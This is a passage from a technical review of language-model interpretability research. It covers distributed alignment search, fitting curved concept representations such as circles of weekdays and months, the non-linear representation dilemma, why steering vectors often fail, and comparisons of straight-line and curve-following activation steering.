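h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The hypothesis is that it stores *p* and *q* separately and then combines them. In the base input, *p* is false and *q* is true. In the source input, both are true. Copying the stored value of *p* from the source run into the base run should therefore change the output to "true".

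If h₁ holds *p*, copying h₁ should be enough to change the output to "true". But this gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". The hypothesis seems wrong only because the hidden units are *p* and *q* rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, the units become 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

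In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it:

1. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable.
2. Make many pairs of inputs, and use the causal model to work out the answer that each swap should produce.
3. Rotate both activations, swap the chosen coordinates, rotate back and finish the forward pass.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the network's answers match the expected ones as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

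As in the benchmark, the score is the share of swaps that succeed (interchange intervention accuracy). A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns the number of dimensions.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that both pairs contain equal objects or neither does. DAS found subspaces in the first layer for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" that passed every swap, while the best groups of individual neurons passed 73% of swaps. A second rotation could not split the subspace for the first pair into parts that identify the objects, so the network seems to have already computed equality by the first layer.

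In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace that passed every swap for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second rotation split this subspace almost perfectly into representations of the two words' identities. A subspace can therefore pass every swap while holding the information needed to compute a variable rather than the variable itself.

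DAS could find the plane that contains the circle of months, but not a coordinate along the circle. It also copies values only from real inputs, so it never tests the points between months.

### Scoring candidate shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, test specific shapes. The analyst gives each input a numerical label, such as a date expressed as a fraction of the year, and states how far apart any two labels should be. With δ as the difference between two labels, some of the options are:

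| Shape | Distance | 1 January to 1 April | 1 January to 1 July | 1 January to 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 0.77 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |
| Clusters | 1 for any two different labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Multi-dimensional scaling, a standard technique, turns these distances into ideal positions in three dimensions. Linear regression then fits a matrix *W* that maps activations to those positions. The measure of fit is the stress on held-out activations:

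S = Σ (‖Whᵢ − Whⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

where dᵢⱼ is the ideal distance between inputs *i* and *j*. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better.

Their prompts describe three people doing something at different times, then end with an unfinished sentence about one of them, such as "The first person that took a bus was". For dates in Llama 3.2 3B, the circle scored 2.27, the semicircle 2.15, the line 1.85 and clusters 0.46. Durations fit a logarithmic line best, though the researchers note that this may be because their durations were spaced logarithmically. The shape also depended on the question. When the question was who did something in spring, the dates at the end of the prompt formed clusters instead of a circle.

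In cross-validation, the best shape was often not significantly better than the next two or three. Tiblias and colleagues then resampled the data 500 times and found a clear winner for almost every task. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because resampling the same data more often can make a tiny difference statistically significant without adding evidence.

A bigger problem is that the linear map can produce a shape the activations don't have. Suppose a network stores the months along twelve perpendicular directions. A linear map can still send each direction to its place on a circle or a line, so both shapes would have almost no stress. Low stress therefore shows only that a linear map can read the concept out in that shape. The clusters hypothesis would be correct in this case but would score badly, because at most four points can be equally spaced in three dimensions.

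Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the subspace by adding random noise to it at the date tokens in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces had no detectable effect until they had about 100 dimensions. This is good evidence that the model needs the information in the subspace, but not that the information is arranged in a circle, since noise would damage any arrangement.

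### Finding a curve among other concepts

The shapes above come from a list. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, estimates the curve from the data instead, while allowing for other concepts in the same activation. The model is

h = φ(z) + η

where *z* is the value of the concept, φ(z) is a point on its curve, and η is everything else in the activation. If η is independent of *z*, the average activation for each value of *z* is φ(z) plus a constant, so the averages trace the curve.

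Averages are noisy if few inputs share a value. Modell's Manifold Probe pools information from nearby values:

1. Find a smooth function f(z) and a linear readout w·h + c that agree as closely as possible, by minimising Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·hᵢ − c)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise it could just be zero everywhere.
2. Find further functions in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
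3. For each function fₖ, use regression to find the direction uₖ in which activations move as fₖ changes.
4. Add up the results: φ(z) ≈ u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

With an ordinary probe, the analyst chooses the function in advance, usually the value itself. The Manifold Probe learns the function, so if the months form a perfect circle, it should find a cosine and a sine without the analyst suggesting them. It also learns the readout *w* separately from the direction *u*, which avoids the mistake of using a probe as a steering vector, as in the earlier "cat" and "happy" example.

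Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books. At layer 16, the first function was almost exactly the year. The first five functions roughly picked out decades after a rotation that made them easier to interpret, and linear readouts predicted them on held-out works with R² values of 0.34 to 0.44. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the functions picked out individual states.

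To test whether the model uses the time curve, Modell added 100·φ(z) to the activation at the end of each title, for target years from 1950 to 2020. The edits made the model more likely to give a release date within two years of the target. They worked best at layers 8 and 14 and had no effect from layer 20 onward. This shows that the fitted directions affect the answer, but it is weak evidence that the model uses the curve. Adding a point on the curve leaves the original date in place, so the edited activation may not lie on the curve. Adding φ(new year) − φ(old year) would be a cleaner test. Modell also compared the edits only with unedited runs, not with a single straight steering vector.

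The independence assumption is probably false in most datasets. If the older works in a dataset are mostly books and the newer ones mostly songs, the fitted curve will partly represent the difference between books and songs. The method may also need tens of thousands of examples, although Modell suggests applying PCA first when there are fewer.

### Joining centroids with a curve

There is a simpler method for concepts with only a few values. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) uses it for steering experiments. The method reduces the activations with PCA, averages them for each value, and joins these averages with a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces.

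The analyst has to supply several things:

- The variable. For "four months from January", the centroids could be averages for the starting month or for the answer. If a layer holds only the answer and every offset is equally common, averaging by starting month puts all twelve centroids in about the same place.
- The order of the values.
- The topology, meaning whether the curve is open or closed. A closed curve through the years of the twentieth century would include a stretch from 1999 back to 1900 that represents nothing. An open curve through the months would have no short route from December to January.

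A wrong order is easy to miss because the spline passes through every centroid in any order. If the centroids for the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, joining them in calendar order with straight lines gives a closed path of length 6.2. In alphabetical order the length is 14.9, because the path keeps cutting across the circle.

We can detect the mistake by leaving out a value, such as July, and estimating it as the midpoint of its two neighbours. The estimate misses July by 0.13 in calendar order, where the neighbours are June and August, but by 1.10 in alphabetical order, where they are January and June.

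### The non-linear representation dilemma

The idea behind DAS doesn't require a rotation. Geiger and colleagues define the swap for any invertible function, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS the same way. Since some concepts are curved, a function more flexible than a rotation seems like an obvious improvement.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that unlimited flexibility makes the test meaningless. Under their assumptions, some invertible map aligns any algorithm that solves a task with any network that solves it. They assume that:

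- the possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are
- every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network has room to match the order of the algorithm's steps
- the network solves the task.

The weekday problems show how this can happen. Suppose an early layer represents the starting day and the duration but not yet their sum. We could arrange its 49 activations in a table by duration and *answer*, so that "two days from Monday" goes under "two, Wednesday". To change the answer to Friday, we would substitute the activation under "two, Friday", which comes from "two days from Wednesday". The network would then add as usual and output Friday.

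Every swap works, so the test appears to show that a layer contains the answer when that layer hasn't computed it. The table did the addition, and a flexible enough map can act as such a table. If a swap produces a combination that matches no real input, the map can use any activation that leads to the right output.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They repeated the experiment on pairs of objects, replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network. With rotations, the equality variables became hard to find in the third layer, but the nonlinear map found them almost perfectly in every layer. It still reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

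Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The nonlinear map scored 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the problem extends beyond the cases it covers. The scores of linear maps rose during training roughly in line with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they can't justify a preference for linear maps on principle.

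The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. The maps in the Pythia experiments worked on new sentences, but they scored low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises the related problem that several algorithms can align with the same network.

### Does fitting to natural activations solve the problem?

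One possible reply is to fit the shape before intervening. Wurgaft and colleagues fit their splines to activations from unedited runs. The nonlinear maps in Sutter's experiments were trained on the results of the swaps, so the swaps' success partly reflects that training. Fitting a spline in advance can't select for unusual activations that happen to produce the right answer, so a later intervention is a more independent test of the shape.

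This restriction is useful but not enough on its own, because a spline passes through the centroids whether or not the network uses the curve. Replacing an activation with the average for July will often make the network treat the input as July simply because the average resembles real July activations. The curve can therefore be tested only at points between centroids or at values left out of the fit.

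Kantamneni and Tegmark provide the best evidence so far for the reply, because their helix worked for numbers they had left out of the fit. This supports one shape in a few models but doesn't show which restrictions are enough in general, so the reply is still more a proposal than a demonstrated solution. Its advantage over simply insisting on linear maps is that researchers can check whether natural activations follow the proposed shape before they edit anything.

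### Controls for fitted shapes

Leaving out whole values, such as every sentence about July, is more informative than leaving out some of the sentences for each value. If the months were twelve perpendicular directions of length 1, the midpoint of June and August would miss July by 1.22, compared with 0.13 if they were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Testing on new sentences about months already used in the fit would not reveal this difference. Leaving out whole values is less useful for weekdays, because there are only seven and the network may represent nothing between them.

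Shuffling the labels shows how well a method can fit when there is no structure to find. For durations in Llama 3.2 3B, shuffling reduced Tiblias and colleagues' score from 3.00 to 0.51, so the original fit was not an accident. For times of day, a circle scored 1.21 with the correct labels and 0.99 with shuffled ones in Llama, and 1.04 and 0.98 in Qwen2.5 3B. These results give almost no reason to believe that the models represent times of day as a circle, even though a circle had the best score in both.

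A stricter version would keep each month's sentences together and shuffle only the order of the months. If the months were separate directions, a circle with the months in shuffled order would fit as well as one with them in the real order.

Running a method on random networks tests whether it can create the behaviour it is meant to find. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that were at chance on the task with pairs of objects. DAS could not raise the score in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They conclude that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, which seems too strong given this result. Even a rotation can overfit when there are enough dimensions to search, so a high score in a large model means little unless it is compared with the score for an untrained copy.

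## Why does straight-line steering fail so often?

Fitting a curve takes more labels and more choices than subtracting two averages, so it is worth doing only if linear steering fails because it follows a straight line. Linear steering does fail often, but researchers have proposed several explanations, and not all of them give a reason to expect a curve to help.

### How often steering backfires

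Most of the measurements are of contrastive activation addition (CAA), a version of the difference-of-means method. Each training pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer that shows a behaviour and once with the answer that doesn't.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA on 40 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The datasets cover traits such as sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards. For each question, the researchers measured

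m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

Steering should raise *m*. On several datasets, it lowered *m* for almost half of the questions, which the researchers call anti-steerable.

The answer letters explain part of this. Tan and colleagues balanced the training pairs so that "A" and "B" showed the behaviour equally often, but many vectors still worked much better when the desired answer had a particular letter, which differed between datasets. The vectors also tended to work less well under a different system prompt or user instruction. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, which is a problem because people mostly want to steer models towards behaviour they don't already show.

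In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the causes in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets chosen to match the earlier work. With 250 training pairs and 500 test questions per dataset, steering moved *m* the wrong way on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and 50% is no better than chance. These figures count every drop in *m*, however small, even if the model's answer didn't change. The average effect was still positive, but steering was unreliable for any particular input.

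Other evidence that steering is unreliable is less relevant to straight lines. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models and found that many models didn't improve and some got worse. But one of the three methods, DoLa, compares the token probabilities implied by a model's different layers rather than editing activations.

On the steering benchmark *AxBench* (2025), SAE features did worse than simple baselines such as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute this result. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label the features, SAEs came close to LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, on the same benchmark. Increasing an SAE feature is still a straight-line edit, so at least some of the original failure came from picking the wrong directions or describing them badly, and steering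 along a curve wouldn't fix either problem.

### A concept that steers well

Any explanation of these failures also has to allow for the cases where a straight line works, such as steering the language in which a model replies. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) ran PCA on activations from 20,000 pairs of translated sentences and chose the component that best separated the two languages. The steering vector points along this component, and its length is the average distance between the languages along it. As a control, Srivastav added random vectors of the same length.

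At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, with α = 5, steering English prompts towards Chinese made 99.4% of the output's characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors. Steering in the other direction reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.1%, while random vectors left it at 86.6%. Steering from English to Spanish also worked, so the effect doesn't depend on a change of script.

The results varied a lot by layer. Steering towards Chinese worked poorly at layer 12 of Qwen, and steering at the last layer made the model repeat itself. In the late layers of Llama 3.2 1B, random vectors also caused some language switching. The claim that steering preserves meaning is based on a few examples, and in one of them the steered model mostly asks in Spanish what the user wants to know, instead of responding to the quotation in the prompt.

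The control shows that the direction matters, but a random direction in 2,048 dimensions is a weak baseline. The experiment also can't be used to distinguish a line from a curve, because each test involves only two languages and a straight line can be drawn through any two points.

### What the hard cases have in common

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a behaviour steers. One is how closely the differences between paired activations align. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair *i*, and let the steering vector *s* be the average of these differences. If the differences point in many directions, they partly cancel and *s* is short. A typical Δᵢ was about twice as long as *s* on the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long on the least steerable ones. If all the differences had the same length, their average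 cosine similarity with *s* would be one over this ratio. So even for the easiest behaviours, a typical difference points about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

The other predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along *s*. They hardly overlapped for behaviours that steered well, but overlapped heavily for the others.

Braun concludes that a single straight direction poorly approximates the representations of the hard behaviours. This is plausible, but agreement can also be poor when the representation is perfectly linear. Suppose Δᵢ is *b* + *t* when the desired answer is "B" and *b* − *t* when it is "A", where *b* is the effect of the behaviour and *t* is the effect of the letter. If each letter is the desired answer equally often, the steering vector, which is the average of these differences, is exactly *b*. If *t* is perpendicular to *b* and four times as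 long, each difference is 4.1 times as long as the steering vector, much like in the worst datasets. Agreement is poor here only because the letters affect the activation more than the behaviour does.

Braun also found that other linear methods could separate the two groups even for the hard behaviours. This is very weak evidence that a straight code exists and CAA misses it, because Braun fitted and tested the boundary on the same 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions. A flat boundary can separate that few points in that many dimensions almost however we label them.

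### Curvature

If a concept lies on a curve, the right steering direction depends on where the activation starts, as in the earlier month example. If curvature causes the failures, they should depend on where the input lies on the curve, and failed edits should end up unusually far from natural activations.

The network processes only the endpoint of an edit, so it matters less that the straight path crosses empty space. A straight edit that lands exactly on the target value is as good as a curved one that lands there.

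The CAA studies don't test this explanation well. Their behaviours have only two labelled values, and nobody measured where each input lies on any shape. At strength 1, a CAA vector also moves the average of the undesired training activations exactly onto the average of the desired ones, so the typical endpoint isn't obviously unnatural. Individual endpoints could still be unnatural, and the training activations come from the answer letter while the test activations come from just before it. But vectors that Braun trained just before the answer did no better overall.

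### Sharp directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, blame a small part of the steering vector. They choose a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and define the loss L(v) as the average of −log p(token) over a set of prompts when the vector *v* is added. For a small change δ to the vector,

L(v + δ) ≈ L(v) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

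where *g* is the gradient and *H*, the steering Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of *L* with respect to *v*. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues (ignoring sign) are the sharp directions, along which the model's response changes fastest.

A small component along a sharp direction can have a large effect. Suppose a vector v of length 1 has 4% of its squared length along a direction where H has eigenvalue 100, and the rest along directions with eigenvalue 1. Then ½vᵀHv is ½(4 + 0.96) = 2.48, and the sharp direction contributes about four fifths of it.

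This curvature is in the model's response, not in the shape of the concept, so a concept stored along a perfectly straight line could still have this problem. The proposed remedy also steers in a straight line. Azizi and colleagues estimate the 15 sharpest directions from 12 prompts and subtract the steering vector's components along them. These components make up 1–5% of the vector's squared length, so removing them turns it by about 13 degrees at most.

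They tested this on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The cleaned vector beat the original in all 25 comparisons of generated text, which covered sentiment, sycophancy and refusing harmful requests. At one layer of Mistral, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. The gains on sycophancy were much smaller. When the researchers repeated that test with more prompts, the gains were between 0.01 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

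The consistency is impressive, but the comparison used only one steering strength, α, for each behaviour. In Llama, removing the sharp part also shrank the gap between the steered and unsteered predictions by a factor of three to four. The original vector may have been too strong, so lowering α could give much of the same benefit. The original vector scored 44% on refusal in one test on Qwen and 92% in another, so its performance depends on the settings.

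The claim that sharp directions reverse behaviour is weaker still. Azizi and colleagues steered with only the sharp part, scaled up, and report that 53–100% of inputs went the wrong way, depending on the model, layer and behaviour. But they counted an input as wrong whenever the undesired token was more likely than the desired one after steering, even if it had already been more likely before. Random directions scored 60–86% by this measure in most conditions, and the sharp part scored no higher than 86% in 19 of the 36 conditions. In others, including every layer tested for refusal in Llama, it did much worse. Some sharp directions therefore seem to be harmful, but many may be no worse than random ones.

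### Error-correcting basins

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, propose that later layers pull edited activations back towards natural ones. If so, an edit has little effect until it is strong enough to move the activations across a boundary into another region, or basin.

To map the basins, they rotate an activation *x* towards a direction *u* without changing its length:

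γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here *x̂* is *x* scaled to length 1, and *u* is a unit vector perpendicular to it. They pass each rotated activation through several layers and measure how fast the output moves as θ changes. The layers are drawing nearby activations together where the output moves slowly and pushing them apart where it moves quickly. In the models tested, there was usually a region between two natural activations where the output moved quickly, but usually not between artificial activations with similar statistics. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that Llama was least sensitive to changes around the seven weekday clusters.

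On this account, steering fails when the edit stops short of the target basin or goes past it. An edit in the right direction can still have the wrong strength, and the right strength differs between inputs. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese at layer 16, using the difference between the two languages' centroids as the vector. Their adaptive method moves each activation along the same direction to the slowest point of the next basin. The table gives the percentages of next tokens that were Chinese and that were clearly not Chinese. The rest were tokens such as punctuation.

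| Strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Not Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distance between centroids | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Best single strength | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Adaptive | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best strength for each input | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

The last row is an upper limit because each strength was chosen using the result. Changing only the strength in that row eliminated about three quarters of the clear failures, so a wrong direction did not cause most of them. The adaptive method beat the best single strength by only one percentage point on Wikipedia and three on other text. Together, these results are decent evidence that strength matters in this task, but weaker evidence that basins determine the right strength.

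Braun argues that steering strength is not the main problem for multiple-choice behaviours, because the lengths of the differences between training activations vary about as much, relative to their average, for easy behaviours as for hard ones. But the distance between two training activations can differ from how far a new input's activation needs to be pushed. Finding the best strength for each anti-steerable question would settle the point, but nobody seems to have done this.

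### Many vectors fit the same data

Another possibility is that the training data don't determine the vector. For small edits, the change in *m* for question *i* is approximately gᵢ·v, where gᵢ is the gradient of *m* with respect to the activation. With 500 test questions and 4,096 dimensions, this gives 500 equations in 4,096 unknowns. Any steering vector therefore belongs to a family of vectors, with at least 3,596 dimensions, that all have approximately the same effect on every test question. These vectors could have very different effects on other inputs.

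Braun compared seven formats for the training prompts, some with added instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, and no format was clearly better than the others on average. Azizi and colleagues compared their CAA vector for refusal in Qwen with one that Arditi and colleagues had built differently. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.01, but steering with them produced refusal rates of 92% and 100%.

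If the data fit many vectors equally well, those vectors should fail on different inputs. Braun found some evidence of this. The same datasets were mostly easy to steer across formats, but the individual questions that were easy to steer varied much more, and for some pairs of formats the correlation was negative. The similarity across datasets needs another explanation, and it suggests that some behaviours are hard to steer whichever vector we choose.

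### Measurements that would separate the explanations

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different failures and different remedies.

| Explanation | Inputs that should fail | Edit that should rescue them |
|---|---|---|
| Curved concept | Those whose position on the shape calls for a different direction | A direction that depends on the starting position |
| Sharp directions | Those that respond badly to a small part of the vector | The same vector without that part |
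| Basins | Those that stop short of the target basin or overshoot it | The same direction with a different strength |
| Many possible vectors | Different inputs for different vectors | A vector trained on more varied data |

The most useful experiment would take the inputs on which steering fails and try every reasonable strength along the same direction. If steering works on an input at some strength, that input doesn't need a new direction. For the remaining inputs, researchers could compute the direction that would have worked best for each one and see what it depends on. If the best direction changes smoothly with the value of the concept, that is evidence that curvature explains the failures. If it depends mainly on the answer letter or the wording of the prompt, fitting a curve to the concept is unlikely to help.

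Testing the sharp-direction account requires comparing the original and cleaned vectors, either each at its own best strength or at strengths that change the model's predictions by the same amount. Training several vectors on different samples would show how many failures are due to a particular vector and how many to the behaviour.

Any comparison between a straight edit and a curved one needs the same controls. A curved method usually adjusts both direction and distance for each input, while the straight baseline often uses one fixed vector at one fixed strength. The curved method may therefore do better because it adapts to each input rather than because its path is curved.

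## Does steering along a fitted curve control a network better?

Suppose a network places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, and we want to move an activation from Monday to Thursday. The straight line between them is a chord of the circle, and its midpoint lies only 0.22 from the centre. The arc through Tuesday and Wednesday stays at a distance of 1. Suppose also that the network gives each day a probability proportional to exp(−d²/0.25), where *d* is the distance from the activation to that day. Halfway along each path, the probabilities are:

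| Days | Chord | Arc |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday and Wednesday together | 72% | 99.6% |
| Monday and Thursday together | 22% | 0.4% |
| The other three days together | 6% | Less than 0.1% |

Steering along the chord makes the answer less certain, because points near the centre are at fairly similar distances from all seven days. But the nearest day still changes in calendar order, since it depends only on the angle.

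If the network instead stored the days along seven perpendicular directions of length 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be much closer to those two days than to any other. The same formula then gives Tuesday and Wednesday less than 2% combined, so the answer jumps from Monday to Thursday. A path through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday would still visit the days in order, even though Tuesday is no closer to Monday than any other day is. Steering through the days in order is therefore not enough to show that the network itself represents them along a curve.

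### Two curves and three tests

Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering along curved and straight paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", with 49 prompts about weekdays, 84 about months, 48 about letters and 909 about ages. They fitted one curve to the model's activations and another to its outputs.

They fitted the activation curve to last-token activations from layer 28 using the spline method described earlier, with 64 principal components and one centroid for each correct answer. They supplied the order of the letters and ages themselves. For weekdays and months, they assumed only that the curve was closed and took the order from the centroids' angles in the first two components.

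For the behaviour curve, they recorded the probability of each possible answer, with one extra entry for all other tokens, and averaged these lists for each correct answer. They then took the square root of every probability. Probabilities add up to 1, so the square roots form a vector of length 1, and every possible output becomes a point on a sphere. The Hellinger distance between two outputs *p* and *q* is

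d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

This distance is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with nothing in common. An output that puts all its probability on Monday is 0.54 away from one split evenly between Monday and Tuesday. A second spline joins the averaged outputs, with a correction that keeps it on the sphere.

The weekday outputs also form a loop. When the model answers "Monday", it gives more of the remaining probability to Sunday and Tuesday than to Thursday.

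Wurgaft and colleagues ran three tests on these curves:

- Distances: they measured how far apart two values are along the activation curve and along the behaviour curve, and computed the correlation. They repeated this with straight-line distances between the activations.
- Steering: they moved the activation from one centroid to another in 50 steps, along the curve or along a straight line, and recorded the output at each step for 16 prompts. The "energy" of a path adds up the distances from these outputs to the nearest point on the behaviour curve, using −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) as the distance.
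- Reverse: they chose a path along the behaviour curve, used optimisation to find activations that produce it, and checked whether those activations follow the activation curve. The score is an R², where 1 means that they lie exactly on it.

| Task | Distance correlation, curve | Distance correlation, straight | Energy, curve | Energy, straight | Reverse R², optimised path | Reverse R², straight |
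|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the fitted curve does better in every comparison. Wurgaft and colleagues (ICML 2026) conclude that steering depends on finding the right geometry rather than the right direction.

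### Why the distances match

The method almost guarantees some of the high correlations for the curves. Both splines join the same values in the same order, so the distance between two ages along either curve depends mostly on how many ages lie between them. If the 90 steps between neighbouring ages had random lengths, chosen independently for each curve and ranging from half to one and a half times the average, the correlation would still be about 0.99. It would probably also stay high if both splines joined the ages in the same random order, but Wurgaft and colleagues do not report this control.

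The low correlations for straight lines are more informative. For ages, they suggest that straight-line distance soon levels off, so that 30 is about as far from 50 as it is from 90. Either a tightly winding curve or 91 separate directions could produce this pattern. Even the weekday result does not fit a flat circle very well. If the days were evenly spaced on a flat circle, straight-line distances would correlate at about 0.98 with distances along the arc, but Wurgaft and colleagues found 0.89.

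### Steering from one value to another

Steering along the curve moved probability smoothly through neighbouring values. Steering in a straight line often made it jump between distant values, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated tokens was higher than that of any single answer. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, an accessible account of the weekday results, describes these tokens as off-target effects of steering in a straight line.

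On average, the energy was 2.8 times lower along the curve. The ratio is similar across the four tasks, but the absolute benefit varies. Each energy is a total over 50 steps, so the average weekday output was about 0.007 from the behaviour curve with curved steering and 0.019 with straight steering. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday would be about 0.35 from one that puts all its probability on Monday. Two such split outputs would add more energy than the total difference between the two weekday paths. For ages, the average distances were 0.10 with curved steering and 0.27 with straight steering, so straight steering took the outputs much further from normal.

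Straight steering also replaced all 4,096 dimensions of the activation, while curved steering replaced only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. This could have given the curve an unfair advantage, but it probably doesn't explain the result. The weekday and letter tasks had only 49 and 48 prompts, so 64 components should capture everything that differs between prompts, and the curve did about as well on these tasks as on the others.

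A more serious problem is that the smooth transitions result partly from the method itself. An activation near a value's centroid tends to produce that value whether or not the network uses the curve. The behaviour curve passes through the average output for every value, so the energy is low wherever the activation is close to a centroid. Any path that visits the centroids in calendar order should therefore score fairly well, as in the example with seven perpendicular directions, while the straight line is given only the two endpoints.

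A straight edit can also reach any day's centroid directly, so the curve should help mainly when the target lies between the labelled values or when the user needs to change the value gradually.

Wurgaft and colleagues made these edits at layer 28, very late in the model, so that the model would have finished computing the answer, which fits what Feucht and colleagues found for months of the year. Editing there changes a finished answer, so it provides little evidence about whether earlier layers compute with the curve.

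### From outputs back to activations

The reverse test is better evidence that the activation curve matters, because the optimiser isn't given that curve. The optimiser starts from the straight line between two centroids and adjusts the path until the outputs match the chosen path along the behaviour curve. Any bias from this starting point should favour the straight line, but the optimised paths ended up closer to the activation curve on all four tasks.

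The match is still only partial, especially for ages. The score also leaves out directions in which the activation curve barely extends, so an optimised path could drift far in those directions without lowering its score.

For every task except weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues added a small penalty when an activation's length differed too much from the lengths at the two endpoints, to keep the optimiser away from a "high-norm shortcut" in which unusually long activations produce the desired outputs. An unusual activation can therefore still produce a natural-looking output. The test supports the claim that following the curve is one good way to produce these outputs, but doesn't show that it is the only way.

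### Three ways to measure a path

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all three kinds of path as shortest paths, or geodesics, under different rules for measuring length. A metric assigns a matrix G(h) to every activation *h*, and the length of a path π is

L = ∫ √( π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t) ) dt

where π′(t) is the direction and speed of movement at time *t*. The matrix determines how much a small step costs at each point and in each direction.

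| Metric | Formula | What makes a step costly |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | G = I | Only its ordinary length |
| Density | G = (α·exp(−E(h)) + β)⁻¹ · I | Passing through places where activations are rare |
| Pullback | G = J(h)ᵀ g J(h) + εI | Changing the output |

Under the flat metric, the shortest path is a straight line.

In the density metric, E(h) is low where natural activations are common, and α and β are positive constants. If α = 0.99, β = 0.01, and exp(−E) is 1 on the weekday circle and 0 inside it, then each unit of ordinary length counts as 1 on the circle and 10 inside it. The chord from Monday to Thursday has an ordinary length of 1.95, so its length under the metric is about 19.5, while the arc's is 2.69.

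This works only if the network produces activations all the way round the circle. Goodfire describes the weekday activations as seven clusters. If the gaps between neighbouring clusters are as empty as the centre, distance through them is also weighted by 10. The three short hops from Monday to Thursday total 2.60 before weighting, which is longer than the chord, so the chord is the shortest weighted path. The spline is the shortest only if we assume the density follows it, which is what we would want to test.

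In the pullback metric, *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation, and *g* measures distance between outputs. The small constant ε gives a small nonzero length to steps that leave the output unchanged. A path's length is then roughly the total change in the output along the way.

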